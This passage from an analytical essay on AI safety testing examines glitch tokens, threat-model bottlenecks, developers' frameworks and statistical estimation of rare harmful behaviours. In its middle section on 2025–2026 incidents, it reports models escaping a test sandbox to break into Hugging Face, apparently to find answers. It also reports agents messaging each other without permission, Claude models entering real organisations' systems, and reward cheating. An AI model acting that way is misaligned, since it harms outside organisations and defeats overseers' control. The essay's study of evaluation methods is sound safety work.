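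Language models also have isolated failures. They read text as tokens, and some tokens, called "glitch tokens", make them misread it. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes "fort awesome" as an icon library but, without the space, describes a fort-building game. The researchers tested all 128,256 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, by asking it to repeat each one, spell it and count its characters. It failed at least one of these tasks on 22,026 tokens, or 17%. Exhaustive testing is quite practical for single tokens, but there are 16.4 billion ordered pairs. Tang and colleagues also cite reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

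Glitch tokens show that one input can fail while a nearly identical one works, but at 17% of the vocabulary they are far too common for a random test to miss. Glitch tokens and KataGo's blunders are also both failures of competence. A tester of dangerous capabilities worries more about an isolated success in an area where the model otherwise does badly, and neither example establishes that this happens. Experiments are needed to determine whether real failures have a simpler structure than the theorem allows.

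### Access to a model's internals

Anyone who could read the circuit in Theorem 3.10 would see the two comparisons and know where the block is. A model's weights and code determine how it responds to every possible input, so a tester who has them has complete information about its behaviour, but working out what they imply is still difficult.

Finding an input on which a network breaks a stated safety rule is an NP-complete problem, and *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proves that counting all such inputs is #P-complete. No known method does either quickly for every network. The paper's exact method repeatedly splits the range of inputs in half until each piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. In a toy network with two input variables, it found that 8,951 of 10,201 possible inputs broke the rule. The method is already too slow on moderately large networks.

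Neural network verification tools can prove that no input within a certain range breaks a rule, which black-box testing can't do. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and that most were far smaller. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the open language models that Tang and colleagues tested for glitch tokens, is about 200 times as large. The tools may improve quickly, since the one that came second was written in two months with Anthropic's Claude. But they check exact conditions, such as whether an image keeps its label when each pixel changes by at most 1/255. It is hard to see how anyone could define "gives serious help with harm" this precisely.

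Partial knowledge of a model's internals can still help testers concentrate on the places where failures cluster. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024) found glitch tokens by looking for clusters in a model's embedding space, where the model represents each token as a list of numbers.

It may also be possible to estimate the probability of a rare failure directly from the weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) did this for small networks by calculating how the range of possible inputs spreads through each layer. Using about as much compute as 5,695 random tests, they estimated probabilities as low as one in 570,000 with a typical error of under 30%. Random testing with the same compute would usually find no such event. However, the networks were untrained, with random weights,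 and the method has good guarantees only for such networks. The researchers think extending it to trained networks will probably require information about how training shaped the weights.

Srivastava considers a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activity and signals when a trigger is active. The probe can be imperfect if its error rates are known. Suppose it fires on 90% of inputs with the trigger and 10% of those without. If it fires on 18% of real requests, the trigger is present in (0.18 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 10% of them. About 1,200 requests are enough to estimate this share to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, however rare the trigger was in the original tests. But the method requires a sample of real use and a probe with measured accuracy on known triggers. A tester may have neither before release.

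## The reply that hazards lie in a few known combinations

People who test AI models start from a harm, such as an attack on a power grid, and work back to what an attacker would need, rather than trying every combination from a list of 1,000 skills. Defenders of this approach can accept the arithmetic of the combinatorial argument and still deny that it matters much. They reply that serious harm takes a chain of steps, that few such chains exist, and that each has a step so hard that testers can learn most of what they need by testing that step alone.

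### Chains and bottlenecks

Suppose an attack has seven steps and fails if any step fails. Given success so far, the attacker has a 90% chance of completing each of six steps and a 5% chance of completing the other. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is then 0.9^6 × 0.05, or about 2.7%. An AI model that made one of the easier steps certain would raise this only to 3.0%. A model that raised the hard step from 5% to 50% would raise it to 27%. A tester who can run only one thorough test should therefore test the hard step.

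In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind call such a step a bottleneck and judge it by how much time, effort and knowledge an attacker needs to complete it. They think the main danger of advanced AI in cybersecurity is that it could make these steps easy, opening complex attacks to people who could never carry them out before.

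To find the bottleneck, testers write a threat model, which describes who could cause which harm, by what steps, and what help they would need. A museum might worry about a small-time dealer who wants to sell it a fake ancient bronze. The dealer has to choose a plausible style, cast the figure, corrode its surface convincingly, invent an ownership history and persuade a curator. Suppose the surface is the bottleneck, because very few people can make new bronze pass as ancient in laboratory tests. The museum would rather not test a model by having it help fake a bronze, so the tester picks a proxy task, perhaps a written exam on how bronze corrodes. The tester also needs a threshold, such as the average score of trained conservators. A model that scores far below the threshold probably can't get the dealer past the bottleneck, even if it writes persuasively to curators.

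*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind does this for severe harms. The company's researchers identify the most plausible ways somebody could misuse a model, set capability thresholds accordingly, and choose proxy tasks that should track the relevant abilities. If the model does badly on these tasks, that supports an "inability" safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe because it lacks the relevant abilities.

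Shah and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. A threshold may be defined as "meaningfully" helping an amateur build a biological weapon, and somebody has to decide what counts as meaningful and which weapons are in scope. Ethics and cost also rule out many end-to-end tests, so testers can find out whether a model helps a person pass an exam on a dangerous subject, but not whether that person could go on to build the weapon. Testers also cannot test continuously, so a model might cross a threshold between rounds. The usual remedy is to add a safety margin by setting a pass mark that a model should reach well before the threshold. This works only if abilities grow fairly smoothly, which Shah and colleagues list among their background assumptions.

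### Cyberattacks, stage by stage

Rodriguez and colleagues show how threat analysis can reduce the number of combinations to test. They identified seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and malware, from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and from reports on real breaches. A standard model divides an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective, so there are at most 49 pairs of attack and stage. To find the bottlenecks, the researchers studied data on past breaches and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage. They selected 50 unpublished hacking challenges that require the skills needed at those bottlenecks.

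Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model, solved 11 of the 50 challenges, including only five of the 40 that the researchers rated medium or hard. They judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough abilities. Models have improved so much since then that the score is now useful only as an example of the method. Even at the time, it was only a lower bound on the model's ability, because the model could issue just 30 commands per challenge.

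The model succeeded on 40% of the challenges about avoiding detection, but on only 6.25% of those about exploiting software flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues note that most cyber evaluations had concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected evasion. By covering the whole attack chain, they found that the model did best in an area that other testers had hardly examined. This supports threat modelling, but it also means that earlier threat-based tests had left out a good part of a well-known chain.

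### The developers' lists

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its thresholds by identifying the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. The thresholds cover four domains:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- machine-learning research and misalignment, which means that a model acts against its developers' intentions

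If a model reaches none of the thresholds, the company treats its risk as acceptable for further development and release.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned models in positions where sabotage could lead to a global catastrophe, and one concerns automated research. CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, is explicitly based on a bottleneck. Anthropic regards the scarcity of leading specialists as the main barrier, and there may be only hundreds of them. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, but Anthropic tests for hacking skills and puts safeguards on them.

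OpenAI's list is in its Preparedness Framework, one of the twelve policies METR compared. In version 2, from April 2025, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It dropped persuasion, which it had tracked in the first version, five months before Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list.

All three companies test for biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research, but they disagree about manipulation and about whether cyberattacks need a threshold. The disagreement may be mostly about which harms are severe enough to include, but it still makes it harder to believe that the few important combinations are already known and agreed on.

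Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind call their broad areas of risk "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and they leave more speculative risks to future research. They also describe a danger that combines two areas, in which a misaligned model recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out a copy of the model. They expect the safeguards for each area to help in such cases, but say that future work should consider whether combinations need their own safeguards.

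Anyone who infers that a model is safe from a clean result on such a list assumes that the list covers the hazards that matter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states this assumption as one of the numbered claims in its argument about misaligned models, "Threat modeling is sufficient". Stating it separately lets critics challenge it, but no test of the model can establish it, because it is a claim about the list.

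### How much a short list saves

Suppose threat analysts conclude that only 30 of a model's 1,000 skills matter for serious harm. If every hazardous combination of five skills draws only on these 30, there are C(30, 5) = 142,506 combinations to check. Testing them all would cost about $14,000 at ten cents a test, or about $14 million at $100 a test, which a large developer could afford. The full list of 1,000 skills has about 58 million times as many combinations of five.

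Most of the saving disappears if a hazard can combine some of the 30 skills with ordinary ones from the other 970.

| Skills from the 30 | Skills from the other 970 | Combinations | Cost at 10 cents a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 142,506 | $14,251 |
| 4 | 1 | 26.6 million | $2.66 million |
| 3 | 2 | 1.91 billion | $191 million |
| 2 | 3 | 66.0 billion | $6.6 billion |
| 1 | 4 | 1.10 trillion | $110 billion |

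Together the rows come to about 1.17 × 10^12 combinations, or 14% of all combinations of five skills. Allowing just one ordinary skill in a combination multiplies the work by almost 190. Testing every relevant combination is practical only if all the skills in each hazardous combination come from the small set.

Many hazards probably require some skills in the analysts' set and others outside it. The dealer with the fake bronze needs to know about corrosion, but also has to write letters and keep a story consistent. A real attack likewise needs planning, translation and other everyday skills. The analysts could add these to the set. With 60 skills there are about 5.5 million combinations of five, which would cost $546,000 to test at ten cents each, so a moderately longer list is still manageable, but it is hard to know which everyday skills to add.

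Bottleneck tests avoid this problem if the model lacks the bottleneck skill. Each skill on a list of 1,000 belongs to about 41 billion combinations of five. If a model can't do the dealer's corrosion work at all, it will fail at all 41 billion combinations that require it, including those nobody has thought of. If every hazard requires at least one of the 30 skills and the model lacks all 30, then 30 thorough tests would rule out all 1.17 trillion combinations in the table, including those that contain only one of the 30.

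This is the strongest version of the reply, but it works only while the model lacks the bottleneck skill. Testers have to show that the model lacks it, which takes much more than a few failures, and the user must have no other source for it, such as material added to the prompt. Once a model has the skill, testers can no longer rule out the combinations that require it, and they have to consider what else it might combine with.

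Leading models have already reached this point for parts of the list. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had crossed the first of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its public log of policy changes that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its models had crossed the automated research threshold then in force. Shah and colleagues accept that an inability argument no longer justifies release once a model crosses a threshold, and that the developer must then rely on safeguards.

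### Surprises in 2025 and 2026

The record of recent surprises gives some idea of how well the lists anticipate trouble.

| Incident | Was the risk category on the list? | Was the specific combination foreseen? | When did it come to light? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update makes GPT-4o flatter its users (OpenAI, April 2025) | No | No | Within days of release |
| Models break into Hugging Face (OpenAI, July 2026) | Yes, as cybersecurity | No | During internal testing |
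| Models enter the systems of three organisations (Anthropic, disclosed July 2026) | Partly, as misalignment | Apparently not | In a later review of test records |
| Agents act against real people (UK AI Security Institute, disclosed October 2026) | Partly, on lists that include misalignment | Apparently not | During outside testing |

The GPT-4o update made the model so agreeable that it endorsed users' doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. The company later wrote that it had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, and that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. This was a combination of training changes rather than skills, but it poses a similar difficulty for testers.

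Sycophancy was a well-known problem by then. Shah and colleagues listed it that month as an example of misalignment, and cited an experiment in which a model's opinion of an argument matched the user's stated view 80% of the time. The case is only weak evidence against short lists, because the lists were designed for catastrophic harm and flattery is far less serious.

The breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, is a fairer test. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability when they escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the platform, apparently to find the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to an internal research model that the company had never meant to release.

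Early signs appeared in May, when agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another during training. An internal team noticed some of this later that month, along with forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant it was, and OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. An alert at OpenAI led to an investigation on 19 July, and the company made the connection the next day.

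OpenAI had the right category on its list and was testing the right skill, since a model poor at exploiting software flaws could not have broken in the way this one did. But OpenAI had not foreseen who would attack, when, or with what other abilities. A threat model for misuse involves a human attacker who obtains a model, usually after release. In this case, the model was still inside the company, and no human had directed the attack.

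OpenAI identified four patterns of behaviour behind the breach: cheating to earn rewards, persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Some of these are harmless or even useful in other settings. OpenAI trains some agents to communicate as a team, and customers want models that don't give up easily. But the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. The combination of hacking skill, persistence and teamwork was far more dangerous than persistence or teamwork alone, and only part of that combination was on the list of dangerous skills.

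OpenAI found that the agents could do far more by pooling their work than any of them might have done alone. A bottleneck test that measures one agent at a time can therefore rate a model below a threshold that copies of it working together would cross.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July 2026, describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a cyber test. Break-ins on this scale fall far below Anthropic's threshold for misaligned models, which concerns sabotage that could lead to a global catastrophe. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company later raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to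 "low", citing recent security incidents. The rating covers smaller hazards, such as models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions.

*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) reports that a Meta system also hacked a third party during testing. In a post quoted by Axios, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, concluded from such events that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable misaligned model can already cause harm during training or internal tests.

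The lists did better on broad categories than on specific combinations, but the sample is too small and skewed to estimate a success rate. Apart from the GPT-4o update, all of these incidents happened during security testing, so they are closely related and provide little evidence about other hazards, such as biological weapons. The sample also omits most dangers that developers foresaw and blocked, because those usually leave no incident to report.

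### Known threats and new routes

Critics object that lists of threats mostly reflect what people already know about. This is partly deliberate, because Rodriguez and colleagues favoured attacks that are common in real incidents, severe, and likely to benefit from AI. Records of past attacks are good evidence of what human attackers have found worthwhile, but they don't cover attacks that were too expensive or complicated for anyone to try, and an AI model could make such attacks practical.

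Bottlenecks can also move. In the seven-step example, if a model raised the chance of success on the hard step from 5% to 95%, the other six steps, at 90% each, would become the hardest, but testers relying on data from past attacks would still focus on the old one. Rodriguez and colleagues expect AI to change the cost of each stage and attackers to adapt, so they plan to keep updating their set of typical attacks.

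Developers revise their lists of hazards. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions dated between May 2024 and April 2026. The third added harmful manipulation, as *DeepMind Expands Frontier Safety Framework with New AI Risk Domains* reported. In the fourth, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a second, lower kind of threshold for harms that are significant but not severe. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could greatly help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and split its threshold for AI research in two. In May 2026, it revised its threshold for novel weapons.

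Most of these revisions refine a known category; the main exception is the addition of manipulation. Revision can also be slow. Google DeepMind promises a review at least once a year, while developers release new models every few months. A revision prompted by a surprise comes too late for the model that caused it, though it helps with the next one.

A better defence is that a bottleneck test can catch routes nobody foresaw, provided they pass through the same step. Suppose that in the museum's threat model, the dealer claims the bronze came from a tomb. A dealer who says it came from a shipwreck still needs a convincingly corroded surface, so the exam on corrosion covers this route even though the tester never thought of it. But a dealer who forges the laboratory's report doesn't need the surface, so the exam misses that route.

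*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point about catastrophic risks. Blocking an essential step can lower the risk of one pathway, but judging the overall risk requires examining the alternatives and any weaknesses the pathways share. The reply is therefore most convincing where every known route needs the same scarce resource, as Anthropic believes is true of the expertise behind novel weapons. It is weaker for cyberattacks, where even the seven typical kinds have different bottlenecks and an attacker who fails at one can try another.

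Threat analysis can justify the claim that testers have checked the most serious hazards they know of. It can't show how many others they have missed, because analysts choose which combinations to list by how dangerous they seem, and a list chosen that way gives little information about the combinations left off it. To estimate how common hazards are among the unlisted combinations, testers would need to test a random sample of them.

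## The reply that random samples can estimate the risk

An opinion poll can estimate the views of 50 million voters from a random sample of about a thousand. Testers can likewise test a random sample of skill combinations and use the results to estimate how many of the others are hazardous. People who favour this approach accept that nobody can test every combination, but they reply that testing a sample is enough to show that hazards are rare.

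The typical error of such an estimate, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the number of tests. As long as the sample is only a small part of the population, the population's size does not affect the error. In Skill-Mix, Yu and colleagues tested 100 of the 7.9 billion possible requests that combine five skills with a topic. GPT-4 got full marks on 36% of the sample, so the standard error is √(0.36 × 0.64/100), or about 5 percentage points. It would still be about 5 points if there were trillions of possible requests. Quadrupling the number of tests halves the error, and Yu and colleagues consider a few hundred runs enough for a reliable estimate.

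A larger sample does not correct bad grading. Stricter grading lowered GPT-4's rate by 12 points, more than twice the standard error, and no number of extra tests would show which grading method is right.

Random sampling has the advantage of requiring no assumptions about the model. Wu and colleagues point out that its validity depends only on drawing the tests independently from the same distribution. Even a hidden block of failures, like the one in their impossibility proof, barely affects an estimate of how common failures are. But the estimate holds only for the test distribution, which sets how likely each task is to be drawn. People ask for some combinations far more often than others, so a sample that gives every combination an equal chance may be a poor guide to what users will encounter.

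### What a clean sample shows

When testers look for hazardous combinations, they will usually find none in a small sample. This does not mean that the share is zero. If a share p of all combinations is hazardous, the chance that n independent tests all miss them is (1 − p)^n. The largest share that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

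Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean tests, up to 3% of combinations could be hazardous, and after 3,000, the limit falls to 0.1%. One hazard among the 3,000 would raise it to about 0.16%.

Under this rule, testers can show quite cheaply that hazards are uncommon. To show that fewer than one combination in 100,000 is hazardous, they need to run 300,000 tests and find no hazards, which costs $30,000 at ten cents per test or $30 million at $100 per test.

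A low rate can still mean many hazardous combinations. Of the 8.25 trillion combinations of five skills, 0.1% is about 8 billion, and even the limit of one in 100,000 allows about 82 million. If 1,000 of the 8.25 trillion were hazardous, testers would need about 25 billion random tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At ten cents each, these tests would cost $2.5 billion. If each test took one minute and testers ran a thousand at a time, they would need 47 years.

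These figures hold only if a tester who draws a hazardous combination always recognises it. If one attempt reveals the hazard only one time in a hundred, because the model rarely succeeds or the tester used a weak prompt, the upper limit on the hazardous share after 3,000 clean tests is still about 10%. Testers with a fixed budget must therefore choose between trying many combinations briefly and trying fewer thoroughly.

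### One sample for many groups of users

A developer may want a separate risk estimate for each of a thousand groups of users, such as hospitals in different countries. If the groups' requests overlap, testers can draw one shared sample and reweight it for each group, which works much better than sampling each group separately. Testers can hardly improve on separate samples when the groups have nothing in common.

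Suppose bronze accounts for a fifth of the tasks in a museum's shared sample but half of the conservators' requests. To estimate the model's error rate for conservators, the tester gives each bronze result a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and every other result a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The same results, with different weights, give an estimate for the museum's guides. Weighting corrects the average but also makes it noisier, because a few results with large weights can dominate it.

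Wu and colleagues measure this noise with the χ²-radius V. Let pᵢ(z) be the probability that group i asks for task z, and q(z) the probability that the tester draws it for the shared sample. The mismatch between the group and the sample is the sum over all tasks of (pᵢ(z) − q(z))²/q(z). For the conservators it is 0.56. V is the mismatch for the worst-served group when the tester has chosen q to make that as small as possible. The number of tests needed for m groups is then at most proportional to

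(1 + V) × log(m/δ)/ε²

where ε is the margin of error and δ is the chance that any of the m estimates falls outside it.

In the proof, the tester averages the weighted results in several separate blocks and takes the median of those averages. Each weighted result has variance at most 1 + V, so the average of a block of about (1 + V)/ε² results is usually within the margin. The median falls outside the margin only if about half of the averages do, and a number of blocks proportional to log(m/δ) makes this unlikely enough for all m groups at once.

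If a thousand groups share no tasks, 1 + V equals 1,000. If each group instead draws evenly from half of a common pool of tasks, 1 + V is at most 2, and the testers need about 500 times fewer tests. Wu and colleagues also proved that the logarithm of m is unavoidable and that, under a fairly natural condition, so is the dependence on V for methods that sample from a shared pool.

This is very useful for estimating average performance in overlapping groups, if the testers know what each group asks for. It helps much less when every combination of five skills is its own group. A ten-skill task contains 252 combinations of five, so each test provides evidence about many groups, but 1 + V is still about 33 billion.

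### Estimating what nobody has seen

Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey a rainforest. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) cites a survey in which 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 insects and other arthropods from less than half a hectare. They found 6,144 species but certainly missed others.

A formula by I. J. Good and Alan Turing, published in 1953, estimates the chance that the next specimen belongs to a species not yet seen in the sample. The estimate is f₁/n, where n is the number of specimens so far and f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once. If a catch of 1,000 insects includes 12 species with only one insect each, the chance that the next insect belongs to an unseen species is about 1.2%.

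To see why this works, we can set aside each of the 1,000 insects in turn and check whether its species occurs among the other 999. For 12 insects it does not. The next insect caught should belong to a new species about equally often, or 1.2% of the time.

Böhme applies the formula to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. Each input counts as a specimen, and its species might be the path it takes through the code. An input that causes a crash belongs to a species of its own. If no crash has occurred, the first input to cause one would belong to a new species, so f₁/n is an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash.

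In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) tested such estimates on six security-critical programs, using a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing. The estimates had fairly little bias and became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. This was encouraging because the fuzzer builds on inputs that have already produced something new, rather than sampling at random.

Böhme quotes an older objection from the computer scientist John Rushby. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because it behaves much the same under similar loads. Software can behave quite differently on two nearly identical inputs, so Rushby saw little justification for extrapolating from tested cases to untested ones. Böhme replies that the statistics do not require software to behave similarly on similar inputs, and that typical programs do not resemble the contrived examples in which a branch of the code almost never runs. The first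 point is enough to justify estimating how often new behaviour will appear. Stronger conclusions also depend on the second point, which is an empirical claim about programs and may not hold for AI models.

The formula can also be imprecise. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its worst-case mean squared error is about 0.61/n. For 1,000 specimens, this corresponds to an error of 2.5 percentage points, twice the estimate in the insect example. No formula can reduce the worst case below 0.25/n, which corresponds to 1.6 points for the same sample. Other formulas can do better on particular kinds of data, and *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) develops estimators with less bias.

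For AI models, the estimate depends on what counts as a species. If each combination of five skills is a species, a random sample of 3,000 will almost certainly contain no repeats. Then f₁/n equals 1, and the formula correctly implies that nearly everything remains unseen. If the species are kinds of misbehaviour, the estimate may be small after a few thousand tests. It covers kinds nobody had thought of, provided the testers would recognise them as new.

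When testers know what failure they are looking for, the rule of three usually gives a tighter limit. After 1,000 tests without that failure, the limit is 0.3%, compared with 1.2% in the example. If no species has turned up exactly once, f₁/n is zero, which is too low an estimate for any finite sample.

Testers of ordinary software also have far larger samples. Böhme reports that by 2018, Google's fuzzing service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 programs. That is more than the number of combinations of five skills. But a language model's answer takes much more computing time than a typical fuzzing input and is harder to judge.

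### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

The rule of three uses only the fact that no test failed. A tester who can also measure how close each test came to failing has more information. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it answers that query once. A query that the model nearly always refuses may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million.

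The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, wanted to predict the highest elicitation probability among tens of thousands of queries after testing 100 to 1,000. They used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for unusually large values such as record floods.

1. They estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in the test set.
2. They convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities.
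3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. They extend the line to the share 1/n to forecast the highest score among n queries, then convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from assuming that the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of the three forms that extreme values take under fairly general conditions. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is typically 10^-8 among 100 queries and 10^-4 among 1,000. The exponent has halved, and it should halve again with each further tenfold increase, giving 10^-2 among 10,000 queries and 10^-1 among 100,000. A developer who saw no harmful answer in 1,000 queries could therefore learn that wide use would probably produce one.

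For the main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models. They made forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 queries and compared the forecasts with measured values. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores rather than a line to the highest ten.

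The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, forecast from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

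The forecast of the highest probability was within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the share rose to 86%. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these errors may involve probabilities too small to matter much, since the average absolute error was below 0.02.

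Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence. The extreme-value method tends to overestimate, but it still underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases. The baseline did so in 72% of cases, and an unbiased method would do so in about half.

The last row of the table matters even when no single query is very risky. If each of 500,000 answers has a one-in-100,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99%.

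Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful text, or of a keyword within it, because researchers can calculate this from a model's output probabilities with little compute. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and checked whether a keyword appeared. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and were right 75% of the time about whether it would exceed one half.

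The method also worked for misaligned choices. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. When no tested prompt had made the model favour the misaligned answer, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the baseline. Multiple-choice answers may not show what a model would do in a real task.

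Jones and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. A forecast based on only ten scores can depend on which queries happened to be in the test set, and a small set may miss the extreme tail. They checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but a real deployment can involve billions of queries. They also assumed that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, but attackers may adapt to the model and ordinary users may find new uses for it.

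The forecasts apply only to a behaviour that the tester has already specified. They also depend on near misses, meaning sampled combinations that show some sign of the behaviour. If the sample contains none, the tester has no trend to extrapolate, even if a hazardous combination outside the sample works perfectly.

### Newer methods

Estimating a very small elicitation probability by repeated sampling takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer. It changes the model's internal activity so that the model gives harmful answers more often, then weights each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, much as the tester in the museum example weights results on bronze. The method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and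 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

Their experiments also show how misleading a single attempt can be. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when it made 10,000 attempts at each, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. In a larger set of reworded requests, the researchers' estimates from 30% of the requests predicted the worst case among the other 70% well. But the method requires a model's weights, so most outside testers could not use it on a closed model.

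*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method for estimating the probability of rare events using only a model's inputs and outputs. It works towards a rare event in stages. If a tester keeps the most extreme tenth of the results at each stage and searches near them for new ones that are at least as extreme, four stages reach events with a probability of 0.1^4, or one in 10,000. In some cases 200 queries were enough for an estimate.

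The researchers tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only for very long answers and, on the ten open models, for repetitive ones. The method requires behaviours that can be graded by degree, and these are easy to grade that way. A test for help with a weapon would also need a graded measure of progress. RareTrap generates artificial prompts from another model's vocabulary, and the estimates varied greatly depending on which model was used. Eshra and colleagues therefore caution against treating the estimates as rates in real use.

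Two other recent papers build on this work. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) looks for rare events by sampling a trained model's internal activity instead of its text inputs. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains a model so that the method of Jones and colleagues forecasts its worst failures more accurately.

OpenAI has tried sampling from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a new model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations, then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour to forecast their rates after release. They later compared the forecasts with the actual rates. The study covered three releases and about 1.3 million conversations, including those from a fourth deployment. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual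 rate, and the correlation between predicted and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.91.

This is somewhat less impressive than it sounds, because misbehaviour rates often change little between models. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. They were more useful when rates changed substantially, and were more accurate than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

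The largest error concerned a form of cheating called "calculator hacking". Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, especially in how tools behave, and a bigger sample would not remove those differences.

They also set a threshold of about 0.003% for detecting new kinds of misaligned behaviour. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that high takes about 100,000 conversations in which the behaviour never appears. A behaviour just below the threshold could still occur almost 30,000 times in a billion replies. This kind of sampling is therefore good for measuring what ordinary users will encounter often, but it could easily miss a rare catastrophic use.

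### Attackers search instead of sampling

The main objection to random sampling is that malicious users do not choose combinations at random. An attacker starts with a goal, looks for skills that might help, and adjusts the request after every failure. The share of combinations that are hazardous may therefore have little to do with how hard it is for an attacker to find one.

Partial knowledge greatly shortens an attacker's search. An attacker who knows three of the five skills in a hazardous combination has only 496,506 possible pairs left to try, compared with 8.25 trillion combinations for someone who knows none. At ten cents an attempt, trying every pair would cost about $50,000. Feedback can shorten the search further, as it did for the program that learned to beat KataGo.

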